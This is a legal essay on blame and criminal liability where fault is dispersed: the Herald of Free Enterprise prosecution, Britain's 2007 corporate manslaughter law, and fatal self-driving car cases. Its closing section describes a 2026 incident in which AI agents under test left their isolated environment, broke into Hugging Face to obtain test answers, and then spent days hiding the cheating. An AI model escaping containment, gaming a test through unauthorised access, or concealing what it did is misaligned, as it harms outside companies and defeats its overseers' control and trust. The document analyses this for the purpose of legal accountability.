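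Product liability left more room for blame, because customers gave up nothing in exchange for strict liability. They could still seek full damages and ask a jury to punish the manufacturer. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto caught fire in a collision, although the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. The victims' lawyers did not have to show what Ford's managers had known about the fuel tank to establish strict liability, but they presented evidence of that knowledge because punitive damages depended on it. Indiana prosecutors also charged Ford with reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in another Pinto, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

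## The Herald of Free Enterprise and Britain's corporate manslaughter law

Indiana prosecutors lost their case against Ford, but they didn't have to convict one of its managers first, as they would have had to in England. *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), by the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, counts only two manslaughter prosecutions of companies before 1987, both unsuccessful. The sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise that year led to a third, and the failure of that prosecution helped start a campaign that changed the law.

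### A ferry that sailed with its doors open

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized within minutes. The government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the official death toll as 193.

The assistant bosun, Mark Stanley, was supposed to close the doors but had fallen asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure they were closed, which he took to mean checking that Stanley was at the controls. Waiting to see the doors shut would have taken him less than three minutes, but loading officers always felt under pressure to leave the berth at once. The captain, David Lewry, followed the system his senior captain had approved. The company's standing orders did not mention closing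 the doors.

At first the blame fell on the crew. Within weeks, according to NZPA's *Charging of ferry master advised*, a Belgian police commissioner recommended negligence charges against Lewry, Sabel and another seaman. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the British inquiry, also singled out Lewry, Sabel and Stanley, but he placed the underlying faults higher in the company, which he found "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He found that the directors had never considered what orders they should give for the safety of their ships. Managers had not acted on reports of earlier sailings with open doors, and had turned down captains who asked for warning lights on the bridge.

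Stanley admitted his failure. KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster* reported after he died at 58 that the disaster had haunted him and badly affected his health, work and family. The public does not seem to have wanted only men like him to be blamed. After this and several other disasters, the Law Commission described a widespread feeling that junior employees should not take all the blame when the employer, who profited from the service, might be at least as culpable.

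### Why the company could not be guilty

An inquest jury found that 187 of the victims had been unlawfully killed. The Director of Public Prosecutions had earlier decided against manslaughter charges, but after the verdict he ordered a police investigation. In June 1989 he charged the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people, from Stanley up to director level.

The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. The difficulty was proving it, because of what lawyers call the identification doctrine:

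1. A company has no mind or hands of its own, so the court looks for a person senior enough to count as the company. Lord Reid wrote of such a person in a 1972 case about Tesco that "his mind is the mind of the company". A Tesco store manager was too junior to qualify.
2. The prosecution must prove that this person committed the whole offence.
3. If it succeeds, the company is guilty as well. If it fails, the jury has to acquit the company, however badly the organisation as a whole behaved.
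4. The court may not add together the smaller faults of several people, which lawyers call aggregation.

At the time, this kind of manslaughter required that the defendant had ignored or knowingly run an obvious and serious risk. The prosecution called captains from the company's fleet, who said it had never occurred to them that a ship might sail with its doors open. Captains from other lines took different precautions, but none called the *Herald*'s system obviously dangerous. Turner concluded that the risk was "not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. After 27 days he told the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior individuals. The prosecution then dropped its case against Sabel and Stanley.

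So nobody was convicted under the existing rules. A large part of the reason, as people usually say, is that fault was spread so thinly that no individual had enough of it. But the Law Commission conceded that even if the court had been allowed to add everyone's faults together, the prosecution would have had trouble with the evidence that the risk was "obvious", because the company's practices may not have been unusual in the industry.

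The doctrine also rewarded bad management. The Herald Families Association, which represented the bereaved, pointed out that a board could build an "impenetrable defence" by making none of its members responsible for safety. In a small firm, by contrast, the owner usually runs everything. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was a one-man business, and the conviction of its managing director automatically established the company's guilt.

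### Twenty years to a new offence

In 1996 the Law Commission proposed an offence of corporate killing. It rejected the American rule of 1909 because it would punish even a firm that had taken great care, and would still require a guilty employee. It also rejected aggregation, because a court would still have to investigate each manager's state of mind.

The Commission based its own proposal on the observation that manslaughter by gross negligence is a crime of failing to meet a standard. A court can find that a company failed to meet a standard without attributing any person's state of mind to it. Under the proposal, a jury would ask whether a failure in the way the company managed or organised its activities had caused the death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The risk would not have to be obvious. The Commission applied this test to the *Herald* case and thought a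 jury could probably have convicted the company for having no safe system.

The law did not change for some years, and there were more train crashes. In September 1997 an express from Swansea ran past two warning signals and hit a freight train at Southall in west London, killing seven passengers. The express had two devices meant to stop it passing a red signal, and both were switched off. The operator pleaded guilty to a safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine for what the judge called "a serious fault of senior management". He had already ruled that the manslaughter charges against the company could not succeed without a guilty individual. The driver was the only employee prosecutors charged.

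The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal whether a "non-human defendant" could be guilty of manslaughter if no identified human was. His lawyer argued that the company had broken its own duty to run trains safely, so there was no need to find a guilty individual within it. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the court rejected the argument and left any change to Parliament, noting that the Commission's draft bill had been available for almost four years.

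By then, another collision had killed thirty-one people, at Ladbroke Grove in October 1999. Four more died at Hatfield in October 2000, when a cracked rail broke under a train. A judge later dismissed the manslaughter charge against Balfour Beatty, which maintained the Hatfield track, but the firm paid a large fine for a safety offence.

In 2000 the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, launched proposals similar to the Commission's. According to Brightmine's *Penalising corporate killers*, he admitted that organisations had often escaped liability for errors for which an individual would have been convicted. Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act in July 2007, and it came into force in April 2008.

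This is much better evidence for the political claim than workers' compensation is. People wanted a culprit, the law repeatedly failed to provide one, and Parliament created an offence to fix that. But it took two decades and several more disasters, and the culprit in question was a company. Families' groups also told the Law Commission that they wanted deterrence, not punishment for its own sake, though people's stated reasons are a poor guide to their motives. Large fines for safety offences did not end the campaign, which suggests that the groups cared about the word "manslaughter" as well as the penalty.

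### What prosecutors must prove

Under the 2007 Act, an organisation is guilty if:

- it owed the dead person a duty of care, for example as an employer or as a supplier of goods or services;
- the way it managed or organised its activities caused the death;
- this was a gross breach of the duty, meaning that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected;
- the way senior management ran or organised those activities was a substantial element in the breach.

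The Commission had not proposed the last condition. Senior managers are people who play significant roles in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how it is run. Prosecutors may now combine the failings of several senior managers without proving that any one of them was guilty. A prosecution may still fail if the important decisions were made further down, so a large company that delegates safety to local managers keeps some of the protection it had under the old doctrine.

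Individuals cannot be guilty of the new offence, even for helping to commit it. The Commission had wanted this exclusion because it feared prosecutors would otherwise use an offence with a lower threshold against employees who were not guilty of manslaughter themselves. Prosecutors can still charge a director with ordinary gross negligence manslaughter or a safety offence. A convicted organisation faces an unlimited fine, and the court can also order it to fix the problem or publicise its conviction.

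### Few cases, mostly small firms

The first conviction came in 2011. Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, which had eight employees, was fined £385,000 after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. A manslaughter charge against its director did not proceed because he was seriously ill. Many later cases have been similar. Kingsley Napley's *Three companies convicted of corporate manslaughter in a week* (2017) described a worker's fatal fall through a warehouse skylight. The warehouse owner's directors had been warned about the dangers of the repair and had hired a friend's company to do it. By then there had been fewer than 25 convictions.

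Campaigners had expected about 45 cases a year. In June 2024, the Crown Prosecution Service told a writer for the workers' safety magazine Hazards that it had concluded 43 cases since 2011, a little over three a year, and he decided that business had won. The legal database Lexis+ gives a lower forecast of 10 to 12 prosecutions a year. The actual number has been below that too, although Lexis+ reports that it is rising. In Scotland, where the offence is called corporate homicide, trade union researchers cited by the safety charity RoSPA found no recorded prosecutions.

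Large organisations have been harder to convict. The first prosecution of a National Health Service trust, over a patient's death, ended in January 2016 when the judge directed an acquittal (Longfield and Moore, 2016, *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies*). Critics blame the Act's senior management test for the difficulty of convicting such defendants. The old doctrine already worked against small firms, so a law that mostly convicts them has done little about the problem that the *Herald* exposed.

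Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, disagrees. She attributes the shortage of cases mainly to the complexity of enforcement, argues that the gap between expected and actual numbers is smaller than people had thought, and thinks it unfair to call the Act a failure. She may be right about the cause, but a bereaved family is unlikely to care much whether the obstacle was a legal test or the difficulty of investigating.

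The complaint that directors escape is only partly true. In one case RoSPA describes, the company was fined £450,000 over a worker's death, and its director and site supervisor pleaded guilty to safety offences. Convicting a director is again easier in a firm where the director is close to the work.

### Senior managers' crimes and the Grenfell fire

The identification doctrine still applied to most other crimes after the 2007 Act. In 2022 the Law Commission again rejected the American approach, partly because it had been told to avoid disproportionate burdens on business, according to Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022). A year later Parliament made companies guilty of fraud, false accounting and other specified economic crimes that their senior managers commit in the course of their work. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this rule to every criminal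 offence from 29 June 2026. As Hargreaves points out in *Section 250* (2026), a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime.

The change is large for fraud and also matters for deaths. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives gross negligence manslaughter as the clearest example. If a senior manager is guilty of it, so is the company. The rule widens the group of people whose guilt counts, but it still requires one of them to be guilty. It would have made no difference in the *Herald* trial, where the judge found too little evidence against any of the senior defendants.

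It also came too late for the Grenfell Tower fire, which has become the main test of the 2007 Act. In June 2017 the fire spread up the combustible cladding of the tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed manufacturers, contractors, the landlord, the local council and successive governments. By then prosecutors had charged nobody over the deaths. The police were investigating 19 companies and organisations and 58 individuals for possible offences including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter. They had warned that year that prosecutors would probably need until the end of 2026 to decide on charges.

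Responsibility for Grenfell, unlike the *Herald*, is spread across many organisations as well as the people inside them. The 2007 Act lets a jury combine the failings of one organisation's senior managers, but not those of separate organisations such as a cladding manufacturer, a builder and a council. To be convicted, each organisation would have to have committed a gross breach of its own.

### Safer ferries without a conviction

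Ferry safety improved long before any of this. By April 1990, six months before the trial collapsed, the government had responded to the Sheen inquiry with the Merchant Shipping Act 1988 and eight sets of regulations, according to the Transport Secretary's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Britain also set up a specialist branch to investigate marine accidents. The disaster was a major reason for the International Safety Management Code, according to *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise* by the ship insurer UK P&I Club. The Code requires a shipping company to name someone ashore who monitors the safety of its ships and has direct access to its top management. This requirement addresses the families' complaint about boards that put nobody in charge of safety, and it applies before any deaths occur.

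The 2007 Act's effect on safety is much harder to determine. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) says the Act has transformed the way businesses operate, but Kingsley Napley is a law firm that advises companies on the Act, so it is not a neutral judge of the Act's importance. Deaths at work had been falling long before the Act took effect in 2008, so a later fall would be weak evidence that the Act made work safer.

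### Spread-out fault and an act that no person chose

Nobody in the pharmacy case had reviewed the forty overridden warnings, much as the *Herald*'s ferry company had ignored reports of ships sailing with open doors. If the chain had no one in charge of what its agent was allowed to do, the identification doctrine would have protected it. Under the 2007 Act, having no one in charge could be evidence of the management failure that prosecutors must prove. Since the offence does not require a guilty mind, British prosecutors could at least consider charging the chain in a case where American federal prosecutors would probably have to give up.

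The two cases are less alike in what went wrong. On the *Herald*, people at every stage failed to do something that they or a colleague could easily have done. The pharmacy agent weighed good evidence and drew a conclusion that nobody had anticipated. The 2007 Act allows fault from across an organisation to be combined, but the organisation's conduct must still fall "far below" the standard. If the pharmacy chain's controls were only slightly worse than they should have been, the Act does not apply. The developer has an even better defence because of its long testing.

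Causation would also be difficult to prove. After an explosion at a wood mill killed four people, a judge stopped the corporate manslaughter case because the explosion might well have happened even without the alleged negligence, according to the appeal judgment published by The National Archives. Prosecutors in an AI case would have to prove that better supervision would have stopped the agent, which may be hard if nobody knows how the agent would have responded to a different control.

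The Law Commission also thought that a jury would be unlikely to blame poor supervision for a death an employee caused deliberately, whereas a company should expect its staff to make careless mistakes. An AI agent's decision to bypass a check fits neither description well. A court would probably treat it as a failure of equipment the company chose to use, leaving the company answerable, but no British court has yet had to decide the question.

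The newer senior-manager rule helps prosecutors even less, because an AI agent is not a senior manager, however much of a senior manager's work it does. Britain therefore has much the same loophole that Diamantis warned about in American law.

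## The Uber crash in Tempe and later driving cases

Prosecutors in the United States have handled some deaths involving AI systems, mostly in cases about self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel that night, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

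### What the car detected

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. The NTSB found that the car, travelling at about 44 mph, detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

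| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then back and forth between vehicle and unknown object | Either not moving or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
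| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

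Two other settings limited the car's braking in the last second. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency that called for hard braking. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car gave her no alert. The car would then brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. Otherwise, it would slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

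Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because the two companies' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track, using a dummy with a bicycle.

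Very little of this fits Matthias's responsibility gap, which depends on behaviour that a machine's makers could not predict. The car ignored Herzberg's path and delayed its braking because Uber had designed it that way. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place".

### What Vasquez and Uber did wrong

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB says she had put her personal phone. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

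She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems, but it had recorded no input from her. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, according to Newsday (2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what she had been looking at.

Uber had made Vasquez's job harder. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then cut the crew to one. Operators pay less attention as automation becomes more reliable, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. In less than a year, managers still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

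Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car. The email also said that a much smaller fleet would reduce the risk of an accident. Like the *Herald*'s owners, Uber had received a warning from its own staff.

The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk after taking drugs. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this ranking inexplicable, because the NTSB's own analysis treats an operator's loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many uneventful trips.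 If the job predictably causes inattention, the company that designed it is surely as much a cause of the crash as the operator. But loss of vigilance doesn't explain watching a television show, and the NTSB itself called Vasquez's 26.5-second glance deliberate.

### Whom people blamed and whom prosecutors charged

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber "would likely not be at fault". She told Wired that she then received many furious emails accusing her of complicity in Uber's testing and of blaming Herzberg for her own death. Experts criticised Arizona, whose governor had courted Uber after California revoked its test cars' registrations. In June, the police released the streaming records, and the press shifted its attention from Uber to Vasquez. Reporters had already found her old felony conviction, and strangers insulted her online for being transgender.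 This sequence resembles the results of the blame experiments, in which people blamed a company or a person after hearing that it or they had done something wrong, though emails and headlines don't measure public opinion as a survey would.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it handed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, another county's attorney. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, gave no reasons, and sent the case back for a decision about Vasquez.

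Arizona has its own law on corporate crime, but even the broad federal rule of 1909 might not have made Uber criminally liable for Vasquez's conduct, because watching television at work does not benefit the company. A prosecutor could instead have tried to show that Uber's managers were themselves grossly careless. Britain's 2007 Act would have let a jury consider the management failures that the NTSB described, although the jury might not have found them serious enough to convict.

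Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She was the only person charged, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that a crash had been inevitable with only one person in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

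### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the technology. One of her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The press blamed the operators for shutting off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the information they had in the control room about the water level was misleading.

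In Elish's account, the blame is more than scapegoating because it follows from how the system is set up. Regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it hands control to the pilot with enough warning, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Uber's representatives reasoned in much the same way when they met investigators three days after the crash. They said the car had recognised Herzberg but did nothing to avoid her, because that was Vasquez's job.

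The idea predicts quite well who would be punished, but it is less accurate about control. Vasquez couldn't change how the software classified objects, but she could have pressed the brake. The police calculated that if she had been watching the road, she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg.

Vasquez was at fault, and she also took blame that others should have shared. She was not a scapegoat in Danaher's sense, someone who did not deserve punishment, because she knew about the ban on phones. But of the 18 operators whom Uber caught breaking the same rule, none of whom had killed anyone, nine got extra training and nine lost their jobs. One who lost his job for photographing a plane's contrail told Wired that what Vasquez did was far worse, and he may be right. Still, much of the difference in treatment depended on whether someone was crossing the road at the time, which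 is consistent with Cushman's finding that harmful results increase punishment. Her sentence was fairly light. The main reason to call the outcome unfair is that nobody who designed her job or ignored the warnings was punished along with her.

The pharmacist is a better example of what Elish had in mind, because she had no screen to watch and no brake to press. That might also help her avoid blame. Elish notes that blame did not fall on the technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. They could not have known that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. The pharmacist might still be blamed if the first news reports said only that she had told an AI agent to hurry.

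### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The cars no longer delayed braking in an emergency, and Volvo's system stayed on. Uber put a second operator back in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. The company made these changes almost two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, so her punishment cannot have caused them. Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit in 2020.

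Public rules changed less. The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. It also asked Arizona to require state approval before such tests, but as of November 2019, the state had taken no steps to do so. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes that involved automated driving. These reports help regulators find problems but don't determine who is liable. The response may have been limited because existing law already provided a way to hold someone responsible. If so, a moral crumple zone could weaken the demand for legal change that we would expect from Danaher's argument, though the Tempe case can't prove this.

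### Tesla drivers and a Miami jury

Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to supervise a test car, Tesla's customers supervise their own cars. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to stay alert. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. California prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter. According to Newsday, this was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using such a system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation. As in Tempe, the driver was convicted and the company faced no charges.

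A civil jury reached a different result in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it, the car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, which left Tesla as the only defendant at the trial in Miami.

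In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. It blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

The jurors blamed the driver, McGee, about twice as much as Tesla, which fits the laboratory finding that people blame a driver more when both driver and car make mistakes. They still imposed heavy punitive damages on Tesla. The victims' lawyers had argued that the company oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The verdict shows that a jury can find a driver mainly at fault and still hold the manufacturer liable. We can't tell whom the jury would have punished given the choice, because McGee was not a defendant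 and could not have been ordered to pay punitive damages.

One verdict is weak evidence of how juries usually decide. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California over crashes that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot, and many disputes never reach a jury. Tesla settled a case in June 2026 over a 2023 death in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Such settlements compensate families without a jury deciding who was at fault.

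The Tesla cases changed the cars more than they changed liability law. After investigating a series of crashes, NHTSA obtained a recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the changes had worked.

### Cruise and the account it gave to regulators

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

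Cruise might have avoided much of the blame, because a person had caused the first collision and left the scene. But when its staff met regulators the next day, they did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interfered when they tried to show the full video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that the staff had intended to deceive them.

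In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. A false report is much easier to prosecute than a driving error. Nobody at Cruise meant the car to drag anyone, but the people who wrote the report could have known what it left out. A company can therefore act with criminal intent when it conceals a harm, even if it caused that harm unintentionally.

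Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives. None of them faced criminal charges, but losing their jobs was a more visible penalty than Uber's leaders had faced. None of Uber's leaders had lost their jobs over Herzberg's death, which surprised some employees. Cruise also recalled its 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, but the public benefited little from the repair because General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

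California changed its rules in 2024, partly because police had no driver to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic law. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice to the company instead. This is a small example of legislators making a company answerable when there is no human driver, but the notice enforces traffic rules and does not punish anyone for a death.

### Driverless cars in 2026

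In January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators looked into Waymo, and prosecutors had no driver to consider charging.

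In a more serious crash in July, a passenger car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo taxi, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two of the taxi's passengers reported injuries. Nothing in this account suggests that the taxi was to blame.

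Regulators have also investigated Waymo over dangerous driving that had not necessarily injured anyone. In November, International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported a federal investigation covering nearly 2,900 of its taxis. Waymo had changed its software to stop the cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, but reports of them doing so continued.

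A case in which the car still had a driver went very differently. In June, a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a house in Texas at high speed, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. *US auto regulator opens special probe* (The Star, 2026) describes the federal investigation that followed. By early July, prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter, according to *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (Chen, 2026). The driver may well have deserved the charge, so the case does not show that prosecutors simply charge the nearest person. The Santa Monica crash caused minor injuries, so it is also a weak test of what the public would demand after a death. A case in which a driverless car killed a child through its own clear error would be a much better test, because there would be no driver whose conduct the police could investigate.

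## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so prosecutors had no human hacker to charge, just as they have no driver to charge when a driverless car hits someone. This is the closest real event so far to the pharmacy case, because the agents got past a safeguard to finish a task that people had given them. But nobody was physically hurt, and the same company had built the agents, put them to work and set the task.

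### A test that reached another company

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that the company says it never meant to release. OpenAI told agents running on these models to attack practice targets in an isolated environment, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable. According to the company's first statement, OpenAI (2026), the agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, though no one had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

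Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later described the scale to a Senate subcommittee. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said they then spent days trying to conceal that they had cheated. A prosecutor would present such concealment by a human employee as evidence of a guilty mind.

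Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a fuller sequence, which begins two months before the intrusion.

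| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave messages for one another, and some reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the hacking test. They advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and fix several weaknesses. |
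| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents did it. |
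| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The July 19 alert was internal, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. For about a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI did not know that its agents had done it.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI firms have disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked outside companies or government websites. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many more may never become public.

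### The missing intent

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The parts that best fit this case punish a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information or causes damage. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, partly to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake.

A prosecutor could easily show that the access was unauthorised and that the agents took information, but would struggle to find a person who intended it. The agents behaved as though they intended it, but they can't be defendants, and nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has published suggests that any employee wanted them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The 1909 railway rule doesn't help, because it attributes an employee's intent to the company and so requires a guilty employee. Paul Ohm, a law professor at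 Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, which legislators wrote for human perpetrators.

The most common of three opposing arguments is that OpenAI was reckless. It told thousands of agents to hack, removed some of their safeguards, and relied on an isolated environment that had already failed. This is a strong moral criticism, but recklessness matters little under the Act. One of its offences covers damage that a hacker causes recklessly, but only if the hacker entered the computer intentionally.

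Prior warning gives a prosecutor a more promising argument. After 5 July, people at OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken over a system they had no permission to control, and the tests resumed two days later. A prosecutor might call that wilful blindness. But the staff investigated, shut down the service and reported the flaw to the company that made the software, which seems more like an inadequate repair than a refusal to learn the facts. Wilful blindness would also prove only knowledge, and knowing that agents might escape is not the same as intending them to enter another company's computers.

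A third argument would treat OpenAI as knowing everything its staff knew. One team had seen the agents' messages in May, others handled the alerts in June and July, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. A court that accepted this argument would find a much more alarming picture than any one employee may have had. That would help to prove negligence, or recklessness under a law that punished it. It wouldn't prove intent, because combining the knowledge of employees who each meant no harm doesn't show that anyone intended harm.

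Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's algorithms as its employees fits this case better than the pharmacy case. OpenAI controlled the agents, and an employee who broke into another firm's servers and hid the evidence would plainly be guilty. But the 1909 rule requires the employee to have meant at least partly to benefit the company. These agents were cheating on a test that OpenAI had set to learn something, so it isn't obvious that they meant to benefit OpenAI.

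British law has a similar weakness. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the relevant statute dates from 1990 and may not easily cover a company that releases such a system negligently or recklessly.

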